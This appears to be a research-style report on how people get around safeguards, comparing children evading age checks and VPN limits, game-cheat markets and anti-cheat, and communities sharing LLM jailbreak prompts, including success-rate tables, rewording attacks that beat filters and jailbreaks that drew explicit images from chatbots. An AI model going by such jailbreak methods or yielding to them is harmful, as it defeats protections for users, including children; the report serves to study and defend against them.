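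The listed ages are harder to classify. Some children may have changed their age to avoid the ban, while others may have entered a false birth year long before anyone proposed the ban. The parents' survey did not list this reason, which may be why more parents chose "not asked" or "another method".

eSafety suggests that few children used VPNs and other workarounds because few needed to. If so, the 7.4% says little about how many would turn to a VPN once platforms started checking everyone. Surveys of a weak safeguard tend to find low-effort methods, and it would be risky to assume that children would stop there against a stronger one.

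eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, also reports that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same age check until it put them at 16 or over. If a face check wrongly passed a particular 14-year-old one time in ten, and each scan were independent, five scans would give the child a 41% chance of getting in. Repeated scans of one face in the same light will tend to give similar results, so repetition alone should help less than that. A child who changes the lighting, the angle or their face between scans gets closer to five independent chances. In a focus group for Internet Matters, British children likewise said that little stopped them from trying again after a check had correctly judged them too young.

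eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* adds two further failings, poor routes for reporting underage accounts and weak measures against new ones. The second helps to explain how 8.5% of the children with accounts could lose one and open another.

Parents reported a much steeper fall in account-holding than children did, from 49.7% to 31.3%. The two surveys covered different ages and dates, and parents reported the earlier figure from memory. But parents may also have become less aware of their children's social media use, and so reported that accounts were gone when they weren't. Among parents whose child had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% before the ban to 33.3% afterwards.

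A separate Australian study in the medical journal *The BMJ* reached a similar overall result. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, over 85% of participants under 16 were still using the restricted platforms three months on, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and between 6% and 11% reported using a private browser window.

There are some signs that children moved to other services. In the eSafety survey, the share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Pinterest, which was not on the regulator's list, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Reddit also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, even though it was on the list, so children were not simply moving to services without restrictions. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. The regulator says it is still unclear whether children were switching platforms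 in response to the ban or whether these changes are normal fluctuations in use.

### Parents as helpers

Internet Matters found that 17% of parents had actively helped their child get past an age check and another 9% had allowed it or knowingly ignored it. Parents in the focus groups said they did it when they knew the game or knew who would be watching. One mother submitted her own ID at the request of her 12-year-old daughter, who wanted to livestream on TikTok.

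Figures from other surveys are much lower. In the government's survey, 4% of all children said a parent had helped them get around a check. In Australia, 10.9% of the children who still had an account gave a parent's help as a reason, or about 5% of all children surveyed. The corresponding figure from the parents' version is about 2% of all parents.

Part of the gap comes from differences in what the surveys asked. BMG Research asked children where they had learned to get around checks, which would miss a mother who holds her own passport up to the camera without teaching her child how to get around the check. The Australian surveys covered only accounts that stayed open after the ban, whereas Internet Matters asked about all kinds of age checks, including those on games. Parents may also be reluctant to tell a regulator that they helped get around its flagship policy. eSafety promised them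 there would be no penalties, but it still lists the wish to give acceptable answers among the survey's limitations.

However many parents help their children pass age checks, tests need to cover this. A child whose parent cooperates can present a genuine adult document and a genuine adult face, so the check can work as designed and still let the child through. A better face scan can't solve this. Checking again later might, as the age-verification industry suggests, but only if the parent is no longer there.

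When a parent is involved, arguably nothing has gone wrong, because a parent who has played a game may be a better judge of whether it suits a 13-year-old than a rule written for every 13-year-old in the country. But some children act alone. When BMG Research matched children's answers with their parents' answers, 14% of children had got around a check without their parent knowing. The share was 8% at ages 11 and 12 and 18% at 16 and 17.

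Internet Matters found that children who talk to their parents about what they do online were less likely to get around age checks (26%) than those who don't (37%). In its response, the age-verification industry cites this as evidence that open communication protects children. That may be true, but children who get around age checks also have a reason to hide it from their parents, which could help explain the difference.

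### VPNs in surveys and in usage records

Usage records show what people did without relying on what they are willing to say in a survey. The best-known example is data on VPN apps. According to Ofcom figures quoted by BMG Research, the number of people in the UK using these apps each day doubled to around 1.5 million after the new rules came into force. By November 2025 it had fallen to 900,000, still about a fifth above the level before the rise.

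The timing leaves little doubt that age checks caused much of the jump, but the count doesn't show how much of it came from children. The rules also required adults to prove their age to visit pornography sites, and many may have used a VPN to avoid submitting a passport.

Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in October and November 2025 and found that 8% had used a VPN in the past year, a share that had not changed significantly in two years (Freeman-Tayler, 2025, *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use*). Of those users, 16% said they wanted to reach restricted adult content, though Freeman-Tayler expects the true share to be higher.

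The data are too weak to show that there was no rise. If the earlier rounds of the survey were about the same size, a change of less than roughly 2.4 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. The UK has around seven million children in this age range, so the survey could have missed more than 100,000 new users. It is better evidence against the claim that children made up most of the 750,000 or so extra daily users. That would have required a rise of at least five percentage points, which a survey of this size should have detected if the children answered honestly.

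The government's survey is less reassuring, finding that 22% of children had used a VPN in the past three months. Age doesn't explain the difference, because Freeman-Tayler reported 11% among 15- to 17-year-olds over a year, while the government survey found 25% among 16- and 17-year-olds in three months. BMG Research also cites an Ofcom survey from March 2026 in which 25% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the past six months. With two surveys finding rates far above 8%, the low figure looks like the outlier, perhaps because of how that survey worded the question or recruited the children.

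VPN use may also have grown recently. In the government survey, 54% of VPN users, or about 14% of all children, said they had started within the past year. The share who had ever used a VPN was only 14 points higher at ages 16 and 17 than at 11 and 12, or about three points per year of age. If use had been steady for years, far fewer children should have started in the past year. Children don't report dates reliably, but an error large enough to explain this difference would be surprising.

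More VPN use doesn't necessarily mean more circumvention. The most common reason children gave for using a VPN was to keep their activity private (30%), while 22%, or 7% of all children, said they wanted age-restricted websites, apps or games. In a separate question about ways of getting past age checks, 10% of all children said they had used settings or tools that changed their apparent location. The question avoided the term VPN so as not to teach children the method. Some of the 10% had earlier said they had never used a VPN. Either they had only changed their region settings, or they had become more candid as the survey went on.

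### Parental controls and school filters

The main circumvention questions in both UK surveys were about age-based limits set by services. Parents and schools also set limits, through controls on a child's device or account and filters on a network, but the surveys cover these mostly in passing.

BMG Research asked children who used a VPN to reach particular websites, apps or games why they needed one. About half (53%) said the content was not available in their country, 41% said they were not old enough, and 40% said their school or home network blocked it. The last group is about 3% of all children, a figure that leaves out children who get around a filter in some other way.

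A network filter and an age check fail for different reasons. The filter has to recognise what a child is trying to open, regardless of the age the child claims to be, and a VPN hides this by encrypting the traffic. A school filter also covers only the school's network, so a child can avoid it by using mobile data.

Device controls have a similar weakness. In the Internet Matters survey, 8% of children had used someone else's device and 9% someone else's login to get at things they were too young for. Controls on a child's own tablet don't apply to a brother's phone, and a parent's login usually has adult permissions. These are among the least technical methods in either survey, and a test in which the pretend child has only one locked-down device and one account would miss both.

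Controls also depend on an adult to set them up and keep watching. In the Internet Matters survey, 64% of parents had noticed new or improved controls, including limits on screen time and ways to approve changes a child makes to settings. They were less sure they could keep up. One father of a 14-year-old said that policing her platforms "could be a full-time job".

In the government survey, the share of parents who said they did not try to limit what their child did online rose from 2% for 11- and 12-year-olds to 6% at ages 13 to 15 and 22% at 16 and 17. The share of VPN users who had set up the VPN without help also rose with age, from 24% in the youngest group to 46% in the oldest. So the children most able to get around parental controls are also the least likely to have them, and a simple comparison of children with and without controls could make the controls look more effective than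 they are.

### Tries, time and the person behind a download

The 74% success rate among children who tried is cumulative, and the number of tries behind it is unknown. If every child had tried once, the chance of success per try would be 74%. If each had tried five times with the same fixed chance, it would be about 23%, and with 20 tries only about 6%. A limit on retries would do almost nothing if the check fails 74% of the time, but it would help a great deal if the check stops 94 attempts in 100 and children get through by trying repeatedly.

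Children probably wouldn't remember how often they had tried over several years, but they might remember their latest attempt. A survey could ask how many tries it took, whether they changed anything between tries, and, if they failed, why they stopped. Internet Matters found that when a service asked for proof of age, 34% of children chose not to complete the check. Some said it was too much effort, and others said it made them realise the content was for older people. An age check can therefore turn some children away without estimating their age, and a laboratory test of the face-scanning software would not measure this effect.

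The two UK surveys also lack data on how long each method took. Their closest measure is whether children called a method easy, which a child may do because it took ten seconds or because a friend did it for them. People are also poor at estimating such things. Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* notes that many studies have found differences between the media use people report and what researchers measure.

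A platform could use its records to count the attempts and measure the time between them, at least for one account. But a child who fails three times on a phone and then gets in on a tablet under a new name would appear as two people, one who gave up and one who passed on the first try. The platform would then overestimate both how many users its check deters and how many pass it honestly.

Download and usage counts for VPN apps would miss some children and record others as adults, because one entry may stand for several people or for the wrong person. In the government survey, 43% of children who were using a VPN said that a parent paid for it, so the purchase would appear under an adult's name. Of those who had ever used one, 18% had used a VPN that was already running at home. If it runs on the household Wi-Fi, a child can use it without downloading anything.

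eSafety plans to combine its surveys with smartphone tracking data over the two years of its evaluation, which should show what some of the children did as well as what they said they did. The tracking will still miss anything a child does on someone else's phone.

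## Game cheating: what player records and cheat markets show

Online games leave fuller records of rule-breaking than age checks do. Publishers log every match, some publish lists of banned players, and cheat sellers post their prices on the open web. A cheat is software or hardware that gives a player an advantage the game doesn't allow. In shooting games, wallhacks show opponents through walls and aimbots aim the player's gun.

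### Who makes cheats and who uses them

Writing a cheat takes skill, but using one takes almost none. The developer has to work out how the game stores information such as an opponent's position, then read or alter it without setting off the game's defences. *GAN-Aimbots* (2022) points out that one person can make a cheat and everyone else can use it, because every player's copy of a game runs the same code. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (Blackburn, Simha and colleagues, 2011) notes that very few cheaters use cheats they wrote themselves.

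Sellers connect the two groups. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined 80 websites that sell cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. The sites work like ordinary online shops, with card payments, customer reviews and subscriptions that last from a day to three months. A month's access costs between $10 and $240. Most sites have a status page where customers can check whether a cheat is working. The researchers found no scams or malware on the popular sites, probably because sellers earn more from honest subscriptions. Selling cheats is not a crime in most countries, and several sellers stayed in business after the publisher Bungie sued them.

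Sellers don't publish their sales, so Collins and colleagues multiplied each site's visits by the share of visitors who typically buy from an online shop, between 0.7% and 4%. They estimated 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and $12.8 million to $73.2 million in sales a year. Even the upper figure may be too low. Court records showed that one seller sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, but the same method gave an estimate of at most 3,699. The estimate also leaves out free cheats and Asian sites.

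Amateurs who subscribe to a cheat get the developer's persistence as well as the developer's skill. When an update breaks the cheat, the developer tries to fix it, and the customer only has to wait.

### What anti-cheat software does, and why publishers ban in waves

Anti-cheat software usually runs on the player's own computer, which makes its job harder than a virus scanner's. The owner of an infected computer wants the scanner to succeed, but a cheater "will help the attack succeed", according to the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*.

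Anti-cheat software checks whether anyone has altered the game's files or memory, makes the game's code hard to analyse and looks for suspicious programs. It also identifies players by account, and often by the serial numbers of their computer's parts, so that a banned player can't return just by opening a new account. Stronger versions run in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, where they can inspect almost everything on the computer, so honest players give up some privacy to keep cheaters out. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) rates these versions as the most effective defences on the player's computer, but compares their privileges to those of a rootkit, a kind of malware that hides deep in a system.

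Many publishers wait before banning a player they have detected cheating. Valve, which runs the games platform Steam, issues bans in waves, days or weeks after detection. If bans came within a minute, a cheat developer could remove one feature at a time until the bans stopped, and so learn which feature had been detected. The developer would learn much less from a ban that arrived three weeks later, together with bans for thousands of customers. Researchers who test anti-cheat software also can't always tell what the punishment for a behaviour would have been, because the software may simply block behaviour that would have led to a ban (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025, *Playing Dirty Without Cheating*).

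Waiting to punish cheaters lets them spoil matches for weeks while other players see them get away with it. That matters more if seeing others cheat makes players more likely to cheat themselves.

### Does cheating spread from player to player?

In spring 2011, Blackburn and colleagues collected data on 12.5 million Steam accounts, of which 720,469 carried a permanent public mark showing that Valve had banned the owner for cheating. Cheaters tended to be friends with other cheaters. Nearly 70% of non-cheaters had no cheaters among their friends, while for 70% of cheaters, at least a tenth of their friends were cheaters. When the researchers divided the bans into half-year periods, newly banned players in each period had more friends with earlier bans than a random sample of non-cheaters did.

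This pattern could reflect influence or similarity. Two friends may both cheat because one showed the other how, because they met through cheating, or because they play on the same badly policed server. The order of events is also uncertain. The friend lists all came from 2011, so some friendships may have begun after the first friend's ban, and the ban dates are only the dates when somebody first noticed the mark.

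In *Bad Apples Spoil the Fun*, Zuo, Gandy and colleagues (2016) recorded who played together on 1,283 servers over 32 days in 2015, covering 167,432 players. They assumed that anyone who was later banned had been cheating in every earlier match. Fewer than 1% of players who had met one such cheater or none were later banned themselves. The share was 17% to 20% among those who had met two, depending on how much delay the researchers allowed for in the bans, and 8% to 15% among those who had met three. Teammates seemed to matter far more than opponents. About 26% of players were banned after playing with two cheating teammates, compared with about 2% after playing against two cheating opponents.

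Meeting one more cheater seems unlikely to have such a large effect. Cheaters may seek each other out as teammates, which would produce the same gap. Two people who bought the same cheat may also be banned in the same wave, and the analysis can then count one as having influenced the other. Zuo and colleagues argue for influence on the grounds that cheating also spreads where people can't choose their company, such as at a US military academy. That makes influence plausible in games, but doesn't show how much of the gap it explains.

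Kim and Tsvetkova (2020), in *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, did more to separate the two explanations. They studied PUBG, a game in which up to 100 players fight until one player or team is left, and players can choose their teammates but not their opponents. The data covered 1,146,941 matches on a South Korean server in March 2019. The company banned 6,161 of the nearly two million players for cheating.

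The researchers counted how often a player saw someone cheat, or was killed by a cheater, and then started cheating within seven days. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they shuffled the players' places within each match 1,000 times. They kept teams together and swapped cheaters only with other cheaters, so the shuffled matches preserved any tendency of similar people to play together. The sequence was detectably more common than chance only among players who had both seen cheaters and been killed by them, and the evidence was strongest for those who had experienced each at least twice.

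The method can't measure the size of the effect, though Kim and Tsvetkova judge it to be weak. Their counts give a rough ceiling. In that month, 1,185,279 players took part in at least one match with a cheater. Even if those matches had caused all 6,161 cases, only about one in 190 of these players would have started cheating and been caught. Counting cheaters the company missed would raise that share. The timing is also approximate because the researchers had to estimate when each cheater began. For about 70% of them, the estimate was two days before the ban.

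These studies are mostly about the motive to cheat. A player who is shot through a wall learns that wallhacks exist and work but still has to find one, whereas children who learn from friends how to get past an age check already have the method. So even if cheating spreads only weakly between strangers in a game, that is poor evidence that a working trick will spread slowly among friends.

### Price and downtime as measures of a defence

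Collins and colleagues also tested whether better defences make cheating more expensive. They wrote 14 small programs that imitated the building blocks of a cheat, ran them against 11 popular shooting games, and ranked the games by how much their anti-cheat software blocked or punished. They then compared the ranking with average cheat prices on 21 sites. They also measured uptime (the share of time that sellers listed their cheats as working) on nine sites over 37 days.

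| Game | Rank of defence (of 11) | Average uptime of cheats | Cheats tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1 | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | 2 | 69.8% | 29 |
| Overwatch 2 | 6 | 73.8% | 10 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Joint 9 | 86.2% | 11 |
| Battlefield 1 | 11 | 98.0% | 3 |

Cheats tended to cost more for games with stronger defences, with a correlation of 0.948 between defence strength and price, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also tended to be unavailable more often, with a correlation of −0.765 between defence strength and uptime. A game's popularity had almost no relation to the price of its cheats.

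The sample has only eleven games, so the link with uptime could be fairly weak. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.94 to −0.31 for uptime and 0.81 to 0.99 for price. Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate how well their cheats work. The ranking leaves out detection on publishers' own servers, such as software that spots improbably good aim.

Price is still a useful measure because it reflects the work of many developers trying to make money, whereas a count of expert hours reflects the work of one red team. But price also depends on how many buyers share the cost. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for the strongest models it tested would cost more than $14,000. If a seller found one for $14,000 and split the cost among a thousand buyers, each would pay $14.

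Average uptime is a less useful measure of a persistent buyer's access to working cheats. For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one of the tracked cheats worked throughout the period. The average Valorant cheat was down half the time, but a customer who picked the right one, or kept switching, could have cheated every day.

Bans and account requirements can raise the cost of cheating, as can technical strength. Overwatch 2 ranked sixth without using the kernel, partly because its publisher bans players for lighter offences and requires a new phone number for each account. *Watching the Watchers*, a later talk on testing anti-cheat systems, also ranks them by technical strength. It adds that ransomware groups have used some of the same techniques as cheats, so a computer running Fortnite might have stopped some real attacks.

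### What publishers' figures can prove

*PUBG*'s publisher banned 36,509 accounts in one week of September 2026, 23,928 of them for cheating (Kicevski, 2026). The number of cheating bans depends on both how many accounts cheat and what share of them the publisher catches, so neither can be worked out from the bans alone. The publisher of another shooter, *Arena Breakout: Infinite*, issued 11,856 cheating bans in two weeks of August and 10,848 in the two weeks from 28 September, according to two of Kicevski's reports. The 8.5% fall could mean that fewer people cheated or that their cheats were better hidden.

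Ban totals also count accounts instead of people, and they can mix very different offences. In one week, the game Delta Force recorded 1,419 ten-year bans and 116,764 bans for what Kicevski calls "economic-security" reasons.

Counts of blocked attempts are larger still. The publisher EA (2026) says its anti-cheat software blocked 26.7 million attempts in a year, across 20 games with 57.1 million players. This shows that the software blocks some attempts, but one player who keeps restarting a blocked cheat could account for dozens of them, and the total excludes attempts that succeeded.

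For its shooter Battlefield 6, EA publishes a more useful figure, the share of matches spoiled by at least one cheater. EA put it at about 2% in the week after launch. In December 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6's Javelin anti-cheat stopped over 580,000 cheating attempts*, the Javelin software blocked 580,389 attempts and the share of affected matches ranged from 2.0% to 3.1%. For April 2026, EA reported 168,568 blocked attempts, but the share of affected matches rose from 2.4% to 4.7% over the month. It levelled off at about 5.5% in June, according to EA's August update. The 71% fall in blocked attempts between December and April was not a sign of progress, because by the end of April cheaters were spoiling a larger share of matches.

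PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* questions how EA can count cheaters it hasn't caught. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), a February update, explains that the rate includes suspected cheaters, whom EA identifies partly through evidence too weak to justify a ban, such as reports from other players. EA keeps adding new kinds of evidence, so some of the rise in the rate may come from better detection. The rate still excludes cheaters whom nobody suspects.

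The rate also measures the share of matches with a cheater, which is much higher than the share of players who cheat. If each match has 60 players and cheaters are scattered at random, 5% of matches will contain a cheater when only about one player in 1,170 cheats. At that rate, an honest player has a 64% chance of meeting at least one cheater in 20 matches, so a very small share of persistent rule-breakers can affect most other players.

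EA also tracks cheat products and sellers. It said that 183 of the 190 it counted had experienced detection notices, failed features or downtime, or had gone offline entirely (Console & PC Gaming, *Battlefield 6’s Javelin Anticheat Has Blocked 2.39 Million Cheat Attempts*). However, a product that failed once may have worked again the next day.

### Does cheating lead to cybercrime?

The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) suggested in 2017 that game cheating can lead to cybercrime. According to Security Magazine's summary, some offenders begin on game-cheating websites and forums about modifying games, then move on to criminal hacking forums. The evidence was thin. The NCA's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* drew on offender interviews, intelligence and academic studies, and acknowledged that the number of interviews was small. The BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* nevertheless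 reported that many offenders had started this way, while Techdirt's *UK Crime Agency's Latest Moral Panic* dismissed the warning as a scare about children who modify games.

Interviews with offenders can suggest how many of them used to cheat, but not how many cheaters become offenders. Suppose a million young people have cheated in a game and 500 young people commit serious cybercrimes. If 400 of the 500 used to cheat, then 80% of offenders were cheaters, but only 0.04% of cheaters became offenders. Gaming is also common among young people in general. By 2019, 59% of British children aged 5 to 15 played games online, so many young offenders would have played games even if gaming had no effect on offending.

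The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) describes online gaming as a common first exposure to low-level cybercrime, but stresses that the vast majority of online gamers don't go on to commit it. It followed up 67 young people linked to denial-of-service attacks, which some players use to knock opponents offline, and found that eight (12%) went on to more serious offences. Because these attacks are already illegal, the 12% can't be applied to somebody who has only bought an aimbot. The agency also estimated that women and girls made up about 40% of British gamers but less than 1% of the young people referred to its prevention programme, which suggests that gaming alone explains little about who gets involved in cybercrime.

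Later research has not settled whether cheating leads to crime. Collins and colleagues mention work suggesting that it does, and other work suggesting that cheating is good for mental health, but treat both as speculation. The NCA's evidence is better on how amateurs get tools. Young offenders often learned from online videos and paid for ready-made denial-of-service attacks, sometimes without knowing they were illegal. Like cheats, these attacks let buyers do things they lack the skill to do on their own.

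### How far the comparison with AI safeguards goes

People who share jailbreak prompts also rely on methods that somebody else found, and a fix can stop many of them at once. After one update to the game The Finals, half of the cheats that Collins and colleagues were monitoring went offline within a day. A second update a few days later took down five cheats, but all five returned within a week. An AI developer who blocks a popular prompt should likewise expect new versions of it. In both settings, banned users can come back on new accounts unless opening one requires money or effort.

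But a cheat is a program built for one game, and a routine update can break it. A jailbreak is often just text, which anyone can copy for free and which may work on several models. A prompt that failed can also work when it is sent again. If good jailbreaks circulate for free, they may have no market price, and any prices that do exist will reflect only the methods that are hard to find elsewhere.

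Cheating also has victims who notice and report it, and EA uses their reports to estimate how many cheaters it has missed. When a 14-year-old gets a chatbot to give an answer it should have withheld, nobody else is in the conversation to report it, so an AI company that relied on complaints would miss most such cases.

Players also have more to lose than users of a free chatbot. Steam doesn't let players move game licences to another account, so anyone who abandons a banned account loses the games on it. In the Steam study, 43% of newly banned players with public profiles had fewer friends at the second count, compared with 25% of non-cheaters, although some banned players may have deleted their friends themselves. Zuo and colleagues found more cheaters among accounts with little time or money invested in them than among accounts with a moderate amount, and suggest that their owners could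 easily start again. A free chatbot account may be just as easy to abandon. Its owner can also take the same request to a different chatbot, whereas someone who wants to win at PUBG can't do that in another game.

Ban waves would be even harder for an AI company to copy. It might delay bans to hide which attacks it can detect, but it would have to let those attacks continue in the meantime. Game publishers can accept a few more weeks of spoiled matches, but even a day's delay could be too long if the user is a child asking how to hide an eating disorder.

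## Jailbreak communities: what shared prompts and interviews show

People who can't write a jailbreak can paste in one that someone else has posted. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) documented the first year of this sharing in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' tags.

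Those tags were applied loosely. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later reviewed 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from the same project and found that only about a third were universal. More than a thousand were role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to draw explicit content from a model. Many of the people sharing prompts seem to have wanted explicit fiction rather than malware.

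### Who posted the prompts

The jailbreaks in the collection came from 803 accounts, 632 of which (79%) posted only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most posters were amateurs. That is plausible, but a security researcher can also post once, and one person can have several accounts.

Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreaks each, or about 250 prompts in all (18% of the total). The most prolific account shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted its methods to newer models. If the one-time posters shared one prompt each, they supplied about 45% of the collection, so the supply did not depend on a few enthusiasts. However, many prompts were variants of earlier ones, so the ideas may have come from a small group.

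Posters were a small minority of the audience. r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum that was one of the sources, had about 13,500 members at the time. The researchers collected jailbreaks from 183 accounts there, or roughly one for every 74 members. The other members may have copied the prompts, or read them once and never returned.

### How long the prompts kept working

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They used 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's policy prohibited, from malware to legal advice. The table shows how often the model answered.

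| Version (2023) | Question asked plainly | Widely shared jailbreaks, average | Widely shared jailbreaks, best | Less shared jailbreaks, average | Less shared jailbreaks, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, then mostly failed in November. The November version even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the failed prompts, so OpenAI had probably trained it, or a filter in front of it, to recognise the prompts themselves. It still answered questions without a jailbreak prompt as often as before. On average, someone who pasted in a popular old jailbreak was therefore much less likely to get an answer than someone who asked directly, though this average includes topics such as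 political lobbying, where the model rarely refused anyway.

Defences that rely on recognising known prompts break easily when those prompts are reworded. When the researchers automatically reworded the widely shared jailbreaks, the most successful method brought the average success rate back up to 38.8%, and another raised the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Finding a version that beat the original typically took fewer than ten rewordings. Three of the less shared prompts worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

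The researchers also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar text. About nine in ten families were small, each posted by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The eleven largest circulated for 208 days on average. These durations measure how long people kept posting a prompt, which they may do after it has stopped working. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further, but the March results give this only modest support, with average success rates of 68.5% for the large families and 64.4% for the rest.

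These success rates are out of date. The strongest models of 2026 withstood FAR.AI's recombinations of known jailbreaks, so an unaltered prompt from 2023 should do badly against them. Simple methods can still work, though. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that researchers at the security company Mindgard had got graphic images from Grok with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them. The same jailbreak had already worked on ChatGPT.

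### How a voting site sorted the methods

JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, used votes to help newcomers choose which jailbreaks to try. According to Piet and colleagues, people uploaded prompts, which went online after a brief check, and logged-in users voted them up or down. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. Many prompts had a marked gap for the user's own request, so using one took a single edit. The site's creator also sent out a newsletter that had several thousand followers by his own count, according to Fortune (2023).

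Sorting prompts by votes can save an amateur many failed attempts. Suppose a site lists 50 prompts, of which five still work. A visitor who tries them in random order needs 8.5 attempts on average to find a working one. If the votes have put a working prompt among the top three, a visitor who starts at the top needs at most three attempts.

Net votes are an imperfect guide to what works. A prompt with 600 upvotes and 500 downvotes ranks the same as one with 100 upvotes and no downvotes, although the second looks far more reliable. A prompt can also keep its rank after a developer has blocked it, because only users who came back and tried it again would have had a reason to change their votes. Developers could read the list too, so the top prompts were the easiest for them to find and block.

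Piet and colleagues used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people tried each day. They assumed that novices choose prompts in proportion to their net votes, while experienced users choose the ones gaining votes fastest. This is a reasonable guess about how amateurs behave, but they did not observe any novices, and it leaves out people who never see the votes, for example a teenager who gets a prompt from a friend.

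They then tested a filter on the simulated attacks and on real posts from the earlier collection. When they trained it on only the first month of data, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own classifications reduced that share to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged only one in a thousand harmless prompts. This is encouraging for a developer whose users mostly copy existing jailbreaks. But about three quarters of the attacks came from just 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, so the filter was repeatedly tested on text that had appeared before. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to get around the filter.

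The same paper has rare evidence of how often people use jailbreaks rather than share them. For harmless examples, the researchers drew on about 19,700 prompts that users had sent to a public chatbot. They ran these through a small open-weight model and read the 1,200 that produced replies flagged as toxic. Only 54 contained a jailbreak, or about 0.3% of all the prompts and one in 22 of the flagged ones. The method misses jailbreaks that failed on that model, and the software that flagged replies made some mistakes. Even so, most people who got a toxic reply from a weakly defended model probably hadn't needed a jailbreak.

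Forum posts are a less complete record of failures than of successes. Shen and colleagues found that commenters often discussed whether a prompt worked, but someone who tries one, gets a refusal and gives up has little reason to post about it. Ordinary users' success rate per attempt could be 50% or 1% without the posts looking very different.

### People who attack models for fun

For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who devise these methods about why they do it. The interviews took place by video in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each person to suggest others. They asked participants to demonstrate an attack on screen where possible, and based their account on recurring themes in almost 27 hours of recordings.

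Most participants jailbroke models in their own time because they enjoyed it or were curious. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about what the models might do and wanted to expose weaknesses before anyone relied on the models. Some hoped for a job or for attention online, and about 100,000 people had seen one participant's post about ChatGPT.

Apart from the professionals, most interviewees estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in trial and error. They borrowed freely from one another and mostly kept poor records of what they had tried.

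None of the interviewees admitted to wanting to do harm. The researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to a crime in an interview. They had also recruited people who shared their methods openly, which would leave out most people who use jailbreaks to hurt someone.

These participants were also far from typical users. Half had a graduate degree, and their employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities, although one managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Inie and colleagues describe the study as focused on expert users. The participants differ from casual users in motive as much as in skill. A hobbyist may welcome a refusal because it prolongs the puzzle, whereas a 14-year-old who wants a particular answer gets nothing from one. The hobbyists' patience is therefore a poor guide to how long that teenager would keep trying. Laboratory comparisons of novices and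 experts are better suited to measuring the gap in skill.

Experts and casual users do have contact, however, so a casual user can learn a method directly from an expert. One participant challenged friends and family to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot, and another mentioned TikTok as a place where people shared attacks.

In an interview with Dolan (2025, *LLM red teamers*), Inie said that specific wordings go out of date but the general strategies have held up well. She also said that anyone with a computer and decent writing skills could hack any language model. That was closer to the truth in early 2023 than it is now, at least for the most heavily defended subjects.

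### What happened when forums closed

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had grown from about 13,500 members to more than 229,000. Reddit then banned it without warning, citing a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site, according to PiunikaWeb. The Star (2025), relaying a WIRED investigation, reports that before the ban users had been trading prompts that got Google's Gemini to alter the clothing in photos. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Another user supplied the fake, so the person who asked needed neither a jailbreak nor access to the model.

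At about the same time, X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026. PiunikaWeb reported that displaced Reddit users were filling Discord servers, but gave no numbers. Even if every active poster moved, fewer casual readers might follow, because many Discord servers require an invitation. In the 2023 collection, one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because posters had asked others not to share it publicly. Closing a public forum could therefore slow copying without stopping the people who devise the methods, but it would also make new methods harder for developers to find.

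Better evidence on displacement comes from sites that share fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for them, shut down after losing a service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites. To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they took a weighted average of each site's other pornographic sections that had matched the fake-image section beforehand.

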